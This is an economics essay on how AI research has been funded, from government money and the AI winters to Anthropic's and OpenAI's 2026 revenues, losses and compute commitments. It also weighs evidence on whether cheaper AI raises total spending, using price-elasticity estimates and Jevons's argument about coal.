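Some of this research was a response to demand for AI itself, though customers used the AI inside other products. The transformer's inventors tested it on translation, a service Google already offered. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running the neural networks that recognise speech would double the computing power its data centres needed. Google responded by designing its own AI chip, which is demand-pull in the strict sense because a forecast of use led directly to an invention.

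DeepMind's research was further from any product. The company lost about £470 million in 2018, and Alphabet covered the losses. Revenue from search advertising made the research possible, but advertisers had no say over how Google spent the profit. Google's managers and scientists chose the direction of the research.

### Public money and the AI winters

Governments paid for much of this technology's early development. The US Army funded ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, completed in 1945. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, which began operating in 1969. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in the country, mainly for missiles and the space programme. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third.

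These purchases do not clearly support either side of the economists' argument. A missile programme's orders gave chip makers a reason to expand production and cut costs, as demand-pull predicts. But taxpayers funded those orders, and the buyer would accept prices that no household would have paid. By 1971, when Bloom and colleagues' figures begin, private buyers probably made up most of the market, so the 18-fold rise in research effort occurred mainly in the commercial period.

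Public money was even more important for neural networks. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. Hinton spent most of his career before 2013 at universities. From 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives government money, funded a small programme he directed. Academics at Princeton and Stanford assembled ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train AlexNet, although members of the public had taken the photographs and put them online.

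Some of the research was privately funded. Yann LeCun developed an ancestor of AlexNet in the late 1980s at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Bell Labs had also invented the transistor in 1947, when AT&T had a near-monopoly and telephone customers had little choice about paying for its research. The money behind the transistor was therefore private, but it did not come from the kind of competition that the market argument describes.

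Funding cuts showed how much AI research depended on a few funders. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council that harshly criticised the field's results, and British support for AI shrank to a handful of universities. ARPA also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. A second downturn began in the late 1980s. Companies had been buying expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, along with specialised computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain, ordinary computers caught up with the specialised ones, and the market for specialised machines collapsed in 1987. Defence funding for AI fell at about the same time. People in the field call these periods "AI winters".

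Both AI winters support premise 1, because research shrank when funding fell. The first counts against premise 2 for its period, since governments were the most important funders. During the second, paying customers stopped buying when the product disappointed them.

Chips kept improving through both AI winters. People bought personal computers for spreadsheets and games, whether or not AI worked. When neural networks came back into favour, researchers could run designs descended from those of the 1980s on hardware thousands of times faster. Almost none of that improvement had depended on AI's reputation.

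### What consumers paid for

The case that ordinary buyers financed AI is strongest for hardware. Designing an advanced chip is very expensive, and only a large market can spread that cost over enough sales for a university to buy two graphics cards for about $1,000. Governments bought supercomputers throughout this period, so powerful parallel machines would have existed without video games, but they would probably have been much more expensive, and far fewer people could have experimented with them.

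The case that demand for digital products produced the ideas behind AI is weak for the period before about 2012. Neural network research was cheap enough for modest grants to sustain, and its prospects were too doubtful for most companies to fund it. The balance of research then shifted towards corporate laboratories, though many of the people they hired had trained at public expense.

Even where consumers paid for the technology AI runs on, they were buying it for other uses. Their demand explains why Nvidia made better graphics chips, but it was largely luck that those chips suited neural networks. For most of this history, the investment loop hardly operated because better AI brought in so little money. Fifty years of steady progress in chips is therefore poor evidence of how investment behaves once customers are paying for AI itself.

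## Who pays now: customers, or investors who expect customers

Customers now pay large sums for AI. In the three months to September 2026, two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together took in about $27 billion. Two other sources supply even more money. Large technology companies spend profits from older businesses, such as advertising and cloud computing, on data centres. Outside investors buy shares and lend money because they expect much higher AI sales.

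### How much customers pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its upcoming sale of shares on the stock market. An amended version on 2 November added the company's own unaudited results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines these results in detail.

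OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still privately owned. Most of its recent figures come from a 10 November call with investors that people familiar with the matter described anonymously to reporters, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, gave one figure on the record, saying in an interview that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog post hostile to OpenAI, reports her remark and cites a Wall Street Journal story that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

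The table adds OpenAI's 2025 revenue from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic left its latest run rate blank in the amended filing, so the table uses an outside estimate from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion (company filing) | $13.1 billion (press report) |
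| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (unnamed sources) |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion, adjusted (unnamed sources) |
| Latest run rate | $80 billion, end of October (outside estimate) | $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the companies count sales made through partners differently. Anthropic treats the fees it pays partners as a marketing cost and does not subtract them from revenue. This choice can make a large difference. In September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, but the documents its investors saw in October put it near $50 billion. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the difference to methodology. According to Freedom Bunker, the higher figure included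 partners' gross revenue.

A developer's revenue divided by its operating costs, which include research and training new models, is a simple measure of who pays for its work. A result of 100 per cent means that customers covered all of those costs.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11% | – |
| 2025 | 36% | – |
| April to June 2026 | 109% | 40% |
| July to September 2026 | 97% | 48% |

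The Anthropic percentages for 2024 and 2025 come from the annual results in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. OpenAI's come from its adjusted operating margin, which was −150 per cent in the second quarter and −109 per cent in the third. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so they look better. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15 per cent in the third quarter, and using it would raise the company's entry from 97 to about 118 per cent.

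Investors were therefore paying for most of Anthropic's work as recently as 2025, and customers now pay for nearly all of it. At OpenAI, customers pay for about half. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that used no cash. The company had borrowed money that lenders could convert into shares, and the charge reflected the rising value of those shares.

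### Consumers and businesses

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. In the first half of 2026, customers paid $13.1 billion in usage-based fees for Claude and $3.2 billion for subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis of the company's prospectus on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The subscriptions include company plans as well as individual ones, so individual subscribers supply less than a fifth of revenue, and perhaps much less.

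Spending is also concentrated among heavy users. Business users who don't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 per cent of those who use it cost about 20 times as much. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers, which Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of revenue. Many of Anthropic's customers could cut their spending at any time.

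So far, Anthropic's customers have increased their spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that customers who as a group spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900, even after allowing for those who left. The measure excludes individual subscribers. It is good evidence that companies found Claude useful enough to buy much more of it, though a start-up that pays for Claude with venture capital also counts as a customer.

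OpenAI depends more on the public. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the investor call, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 1.1 billion of whom paid nothing. If every paying customer spent $20 a month, the usual American price of a personal subscription, they would bring in $24 billion a year, or about half the run rate. The true amount could differ a lot, because OpenAI sells cheaper and more expensive plans.

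OpenAI earns some advertising revenue from people who don't subscribe. Its spokesman put that revenue at $3 billion on an annual basis, which is less than $3 a year for each non-paying user. Anthropic records the computing power that free users consume as a sales and marketing expense. It hopes that people who try Claude for themselves will persuade their employers to buy it.

### Value that users don't pay for

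Free users and some subscribers value AI at more than they pay for it. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for the United States in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). In an online experiment, they offered people different amounts of money to give up generative AI for a month, and found that it took $98 on average. Multiplying that by 12 months and an estimated 82 million adult users gives about $97 billion for 2024. The main AI companies made about $7 billion in American revenue from these products that year.

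The estimate is probably more useful as a rough indication of scale than as a precise figure. People often ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The experiment also took away every generative AI tool at once. In practice, a user who dislikes ChatGPT's price can switch to a rival or a free version, so no single company could have charged $98 a month and kept those users.

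Investors may treat that gap between value and revenue as money that companies could one day collect through subscriptions or advertising. But only the $7 billion in revenue was available to pay for chips and researchers. If competition keeps most of the value with users, AI can be extremely useful while its revenue funds relatively little of its progress.

### Profits from older businesses

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres that AI runs on. Their combined capital expenditure was about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. After reporting first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The totals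 include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so not all of this spending is for AI.

Until recently, the four companies could pay for all this from the cash their businesses produced. That cash was roughly $460 billion in 2024 and $580 billion in 2025, and capital expenditure took a little over half of it in the first year and about 70 per cent in the second. If the cash grew at the same rate in 2026, it would reach about $735 billion, and the planned spending would use almost all of it, leaving little for dividends or share buybacks. The comparison is rough, partly because the spending totals include leases that companies pay off over several years.

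Borrowing has grown as this margin has shrunk. The largest cloud companies, including Oracle, sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of under $30 billion a year over the previous five years. Some of the borrowing does not appear in their accounts. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The venture borrowed most of the money, and Meta rents the building from it.

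Nobody can say exactly how much of a data centre was funded by profit and how much by debt, because a company that borrows for one purpose frees its cash for another. Still, profits paid for most of the capital expenditure in 2024 and 2025, and the companies have since needed more outside funding. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from selling new shares, and describes a sell-off in technology shares as investors grew uneasy about debt-funded spending.

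This use of old profits fits premise 2 because the money came from private customers. However, advertisers have no say in how the companies spend it, just as they had none in the 2010s.

### Outside capital and promises to spend

The developers have no large advertising business to fund them. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a small news site. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the rest went to its founders. The three share sales raised about $268 billion, about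 two and a half times what the two companies' customers would pay in a year at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic has spent little of this money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion. It wants so much in reserve because of its purchase commitments and leases, which total about $895.4 billion in the amended filing, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70 billion falls due within 12 months (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*) and about $447.5 billion before December 2030 (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*).

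Those commitments indicate how much growth Anthropic expects. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58 per cent of revenue. If that share stayed the same, Anthropic would need about $766 billion of revenue between October 2026 and December 2030 to pay for $447.5 billion of compute. That is about $184 billion a year, 2.7 times the third-quarter pace. Its reserves could cover some of any shortfall, and it can cancel some contracts. For instance, it can leave a deal to rent computing power from SpaceX from 2027 onwards with 90 days' notice. Where a contract has no such clause, Anthropic must pay whether it uses the computers or not.

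OpenAI's plans depend even more on growth. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Freedom Bunker, puts OpenAI's compute spending through the end of the decade at about $750 billion. OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Blake, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company used $8.5 billion in cash in 2025 and expects to use about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Unless OpenAI earns more than it forecasts, investors and lenders will have to supply most of that cash.

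### Why companies build ahead of demand

Part of the explanation is that data centres take years to build, so developers have to reserve computing power before they know how many customers they will have. Ordering too little is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which it describes as costing "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. That was the main reason it went from an operating profit to a loss. A developer may therefore sensibly order more than it needs today.

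Anthropic also states that "customer demand exceeds available compute," which suggests that some of the investment is meant to meet existing demand. But the claim appears in a document written to sell shares, and Anthropic could have ended the shortage by raising prices until demand matched its compute. It lowered some prices instead, which suggests that it valued keeping those customers more than a higher profit that quarter.

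Fear of losing the market can make companies invest even when they expect poor returns. Suppose two companies are each considering spending $60 billion to build a new product, and the market will yield $100 billion in total before those costs.

- If only one company builds, it makes $40 billion. Its rival loses $30 billion, because the new product takes customers from its existing business.
- If both build, they share the market and each loses $10 billion.
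- If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything.

Each company is better off building, whether or not the other does. It gains $40 billion instead of nothing if the other holds back, and loses $10 billion instead of $30 billion if the other goes ahead. So both build, together spending $120 billion to serve a market worth $100 billion. Google is in a somewhat similar position, since people can ask a chatbot many of the questions they used to type into its search engine. In 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making a stronger claim, that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to speed up its own development.

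An early investment can also be worth making because it lets a company decide later whether to build. Suppose land and a power connection for a data centre cost $5 billion. There is a 30 per cent chance that demand will be high enough to make the finished building worth $30 billion more than it costs to complete, and otherwise the company abandons the site. The expected gain is 0.3 × $30 billion = $9 billion, which is more than the $5 billion price, so the site is worth buying even though the company will probably never use it. But if the company can decide later at little extra cost, it does better to wait, so buying early makes sense only when sites, power or chips may be gone by the time demand is clear. The case for buying early is also much stronger for land and power than for chips, which are expensive and soon go out of date.

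### Price cuts and the research budget

The competition that makes companies invest also makes it harder for them to earn the money back. A developer recovers its research costs by charging more than the cost of inference. If a rival has a model about as good, each company can keep cutting its price to win customers until the price barely covers inference. Customers are then paying to run the current model but not to fund research on the next one.

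The 2026 accounts show signs of this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is under 4 per cent of its third-quarter sales but about 25 per cent of its adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion. Its total sales still rose sharply. In October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range. Gulf News credits price cuts and better models for OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter, though its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period.

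Customers seem willing to switch developers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many companies' models, OpenAI's share of spending on the two developers was about 20 per cent in January 2026. It rose to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s by early December, after a disappointing follow-up. OpenRouter's customers probably chose it because it makes switching easy, so these swings are likely to be larger than those among all businesses.

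A developer can avoid price cuts while its models are better than its competitors'. That gives companies a reason to spend on research, but a competitor may overtake them and end their profits before they have recovered their costs. They can then keep going only if they have money from elsewhere. Alphabet can use its profits from search advertising, while OpenAI has to go back to investors. Lower prices could still raise total spending if they attract enough extra use.

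### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the outside capital comes from companies that sell computing to the developers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google's cloud business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through these sales.

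Nvidia has made similar deals. It agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of the November sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Amazon had pledged up to $50 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March, and Nvidia had pledged $30 billion. In 2025 the chip maker AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI bought more AMD chips.

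Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, and the developer uses the money to buy chips from it. The chip maker has its $10 billion back, less the cost of making the chips, and now owns part of the developer. It reports $10 billion of sales even though no customer has yet paid for any AI, and it would report the same sales if none ever did. If the developer later attracts customers, the shares become valuable and the deal was a sensible investment. Otherwise, the chip maker has in effect given the chips away.

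The same money can also count as revenue at more than one company. When a business pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude and Anthropic pays $58 of that to a cloud company for computing, Anthropic and the cloud company have $158 in combined revenue, though the customer paid only $100. Adding up the AI sales of developers, cloud companies and chip makers therefore overstates demand for AI.

Despite these deals, we can still judge demand by comparing revenue from customers with costs. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, compared with about $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, so its customers paid enough to cover those purchases without money from Amazon, Google or Nvidia. OpenAI's revenue covered only about half its costs in the third quarter, so investors, including its suppliers, still fund a good part of what it buys.

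### Demand and belief

Existing demand now accounts for most of the cost of running and improving Claude, and closer to half for ChatGPT. Much of the current construction, however, is a bet on future demand. As an upper limit, if all of the $725 billion the four companies plan to spend in 2026 went to AI equipment that lasted five years, depreciation would be $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at the third-quarter pace, is about $108 billion a year. The real gap is smaller because the four companies also use AI in their own products and sell it to other customers. But the calculation covers only one year of construction and leaves out the $410 billion they spent in 2025.

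Investors' beliefs seem to respond to sales. In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, not $70 billion. By the end of the month, according to Freedom Bunker, the company had cut its new funding round by $10 billion and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $1.4 trillion. It was still trying to complete the round in early December. Anthropic, with higher revenue and far smaller losses, received orders for nearly seven times as many shares as it was selling, in a week when technology shares were falling. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of revenue from investors' other worries that autumn, but they suggest that a developer can raise money years ahead of its sales, and that disappointing sales soon make it harder to do so.

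## Whether spending rises when AI gets cheaper

AI developers have been cutting prices, and a price cut raises revenue only if customers buy a lot more as a result. Premise 3 assumes that they do. We can test this using the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Economists often write it as a negative number, because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but only its size matters here.

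### The rule for spending

Spending is price times quantity. If the price falls by 1 per cent and the quantity rises by ε per cent, where ε is the elasticity, spending changes by about ε − 1 per cent. Spending therefore rises if ε is above one and falls if it is below one.

AI prices change by much more than 1 per cent, so a formula for large changes is more useful. The simplest one assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price:

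quantity = A × price^(−ε)

spending = price × quantity = A × price^(1−ε)

A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the product is and how much money buyers have. If A stays the same, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies spending by 10^(ε−1).

| Elasticity | Quantity after a tenfold price cut | Spending after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | half as much |
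| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.42 | 26 times as much | 2.6 times as much |

If the price elasticity of demand is 0.7, a tenfold drop in price leads customers to use five times as much AI but halves the industry's revenue. A large increase in use is therefore weak evidence for premise 3.

### Jevons and coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal, an input to production. He argued that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Many people expected the engines to save coal, which Jevons called "a confusion of ideas", adding, "The very contrary is the truth" (quoted in Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, *Photons = Tokens*, 2026). James Watt's engine did more work with each tonne of coal, which made steam power worth using in industries that had never used it, and Britain burned more coal.

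If a new engine does twice as much work per tonne of coal, and coal is the only cost, the price of the work halves. Coal use then rises if customers buy more than twice as much work. As before, this happens when the elasticity of demand for the work is above one.

The condition is stricter when coal is only part of the cost. If fuel makes up half the cost of running an engine, doubling the engine's efficiency cuts the price of the work by only a quarter. Coal use still rises only if customers buy more than twice as much work, which requires an elasticity above about 2.4. Likewise, a law firm that uses AI to draft contracts still pays a lawyer to check them, so halving the price of the AI cuts the cost of a finished contract by much less than half.

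Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmakers there cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold. But Britain was also building its railways in those years, which would have raised demand for iron at any price. The example shows that efficiency and consumption can rise together, but efficiency may not have caused all of the increase.

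Litowitz and colleagues apply the argument directly to AI. They claim that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, which would mean the elasticity is above one. They give examples of uses that became affordable, such as bulk document processing and real-time translation, but they don't estimate the elasticity.

Recent figures on computing capacity fit Jevons's pattern. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of recent findings, the capacity to run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, yet companies still bought far more chips. But much of that buying was a bet on future customers, so it doesn't cleanly measure how today's customers respond to lower costs.

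### How fast prices fall

How fast AI prices have fallen depends on the unit used. The simplest unit is the token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. However, this compares one of the best models of 2020 with one of the cheapest of 2025.

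Du also sorted the models into three price bands and fitted a trend to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest band and every 1.55 years in the middle band, while the most expensive band had no clear trend. These estimates are shaky because the two trends account for only 19 and 31 per cent of the variation in prices. Sorting models by price is also a problem, because a model that gets much cheaper leaves its band.

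The average price customers pay per token has hardly fallen. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked this price through 2025 on the OpenRouter marketplace. It stayed close to $1 per million tokens for the text customers sent, and moved between about $2 and $4 for the text they got back. Customers could have bought the previous year's quality for much less, but they moved to better models, and the median capability score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

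A fixed level of performance has become cheaper much faster than the average token:

- *Burning the Bridge* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.
- Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4's level of capability fell about 1,000-fold in two years.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The rate is almost 32-fold for the most capable models and only 1.7-fold for the least capable.

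All three track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen level of performance. That is the right price for a customer who needs exactly that level and switches as soon as a cheaper model appears, but few customers behave this way.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how prices changed across all the models on sale, using data from January 2025 to July 2026. It places the models on a single capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and uses a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of the date. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Other ways of handling the errors in the capability scale give central estimates from 29 to 59 per cent. The list price of a typical existing model fell by only 7 per cent a year.

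A 5-fold to 10-fold annual fall in price is a fall of 80 to 90 per cent a year, far more than Zhu's 40 per cent. The difference in method explains only part of this gap. When Zhu followed just the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. His data also cover a later period, when prices may have been falling more slowly. In his main estimate, the whole decline came in 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

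Customers want finished work, and newer systems use many more tokens to produce it. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps as it works. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents doing coding tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question about code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the cost of AI, estimates that the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. The tasks also grew, from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take hours. If the price of a token falls to a tenth and a job takes 20 times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much.

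The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that the cost of a *fixed* task is falling fast. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models' scores on coding tests with the cost of running them. On one test, the cost of reaching a given score halved every one to two and a half months, depending on the statistical method. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

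Zhu's own data do not establish any decline per task, but they are a poor test. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that it held in earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman's estimate depends on.

### Estimates of how customers respond

The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. Two of its five authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, and the other three for OpenRouter. They plotted how much customers used each model against its cost per token. A model that cost 10 per cent less got only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, which would be an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07.

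Models differ in quality as well as price, and the better ones tend to cost more, so that comparison doesn't show how customers respond to a price cut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash in these data, yet customers used it about one and a half times as much, presumably because it gave better answers. Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not attempt a causal analysis. They see some evidence of the Jevons effect among cheap, capable models, whose use rose sharply as costs fell, but the comparison can't show how much of that growth the lower cost caused.

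Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing the same model at different prices. Anyone can download an open model, so several companies often sell access to the same one and charge different amounts. The data, scraped from OpenRouter, contain 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens of one model one company sold on one day. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell AI services.

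| What the comparison allows for | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Differences between dates | 0.55 |
| Differences between dates and between models | 1.08 |
| Each model's changes over time, and lasting differences between the companies selling it | 1.11 |

The estimate doubles once the comparison is within models, because better models tend to have both higher prices and more use, which hides some of the effect of price when different models are compared. Demirer and colleagues trust the last row most. It uses only changes in what one company charges for a model relative to what others charge for the same model. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes one.

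The estimate also covers only open models, because the sellers of closed models such as Claude and GPT rarely change their prices. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5 per cent for open ones. The data therefore provide little evidence of how spending responds to price changes for the products that bring OpenAI and Anthropic most of their revenue.

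### One seller and the whole market

An elasticity of 1.11 for one seller implies a lower elasticity for the whole market, because some of the customers a seller gains by cutting its price come from competitors and don't add to total use.

Suppose ten companies sell the same model at $1 per million tokens, and each sells 100 million tokens a day. One company cuts its price by 10 per cent, and its sales rise to 130 million. Of the extra 30 million tokens, 27 million come from competitors and only 3 million are new use. The company's elasticity is about 3, and its daily revenue rises from $100 to $117.

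If all ten companies make the same cut, none can take customers from the others, so each adds only the 3 million new tokens to its sales. Total use rises by 3 per cent, so the market's elasticity is about 0.3, and total revenue falls from $1,000 to $927. Together the companies have less to spend on research, even though each had good reason to cut its price.

This is why Demirer and colleagues interpret their result of 1.11 as evidence against Jevons's effect in the short run, even though it is above one. They conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, but they don't measure it.

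An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies selling exactly the same model, since customers could easily switch to the cheapest. Many customers probably don't check prices every day, or they care more about reliability. OpenRouter also chooses the seller for some requests, partly by price, so the estimate reflects its software's decisions as well as customers' decisions. Although the estimate is good evidence about small daily price changes, it is poor evidence about what happens when all AI becomes ten times cheaper over several years.

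### The short run and the long run

A company will not redesign its customer service the day after the price of AI falls. Its budget may be fixed for the year, and it needs time to find new uses, test them and retrain its staff. Demirer and colleagues point out that demand could therefore respond much more over several years than from day to day, which would fit the enormous growth in AI use.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, describe one way that cheaper AI could raise spending. When tokens get cheaper, companies that build AI agents can afford to let them reason for longer, keep more information in view and use more tools, so tokens per task rise along with the number of tasks. If a 10 per cent price cut leads customers to run 6 per cent more tasks and use 8 per cent more tokens on each, total tokens rise by about 14 per cent. The two responses,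 0.6 and 0.8, add up to an elasticity of 1.4, so spending rises, although neither response alone would raise it.

Zhang and Zhang's own elasticity figure of 1.42, used in the last row of the table of tenfold price cuts, comes from a simulation, not from data on real purchases. They worked out in theory when lower prices would make demand this responsive, then simulated companies using parameters they chose to be realistic. The simulation adds no mechanisms to the theory. It shows that elasticity can exceed one if companies behave as the model assumes, but different parameters could give a different number.

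Price cuts could plausibly lead developers to build agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots, and daily price data would miss this effect. But developers also build agents because models can now handle long tasks, and they might have done so without any price cut.

The difference between the short and the long run matters to a developer that depends on revenue. Suppose prices fall tenfold, and the elasticity is 0.7 in the first year but 1.42 after customers have had time to adapt. Revenue of $10 billion would fall to $5 billion, then eventually rise to $26 billion. A developer with patient investors could borrow against that recovery, but others might have to cut research just as their long-run prospects improved.

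### Cheaper or better?

AI has improved rapidly while its prices have fallen. In the demand formula, a better product raises A, so customers buy more at every price. Anyone who sees spending rise after a price cut therefore has to separate the effect of the lower price from the effect of the improvement, which economists call an identification problem.

For example, suppose the price of AI halves in a year and use triples. Spending rises by 50 per cent, and the elasticity appears to be about 1.6. But suppose the year's better models would have doubled use even at the old price. The price cut then multiplied use by only 1.5, and the true elasticity is about 0.6. Without the improvement in models, spending would have fallen by 25 per cent.

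OpenRouter's growth shows how easy it is to make this mistake. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) reports that use of the service rose from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April, and he estimates that daily revenue rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Revenue per token therefore fell by about half while use rose fivefold. Fradkin calculated revenue for the whole period at April's prices, so this fall reflects a shift in use toward cheaper models, not price cuts. Mistaking it for a price cut would give an elasticity of about 2.

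Fradkin also studied the effects of new model releases. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor dropped, while use of other companies' models hardly changed. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, its use grew quickly without an obvious drop in use of similar models. He interprets the first case as customers upgrading and the second as the market expanding.

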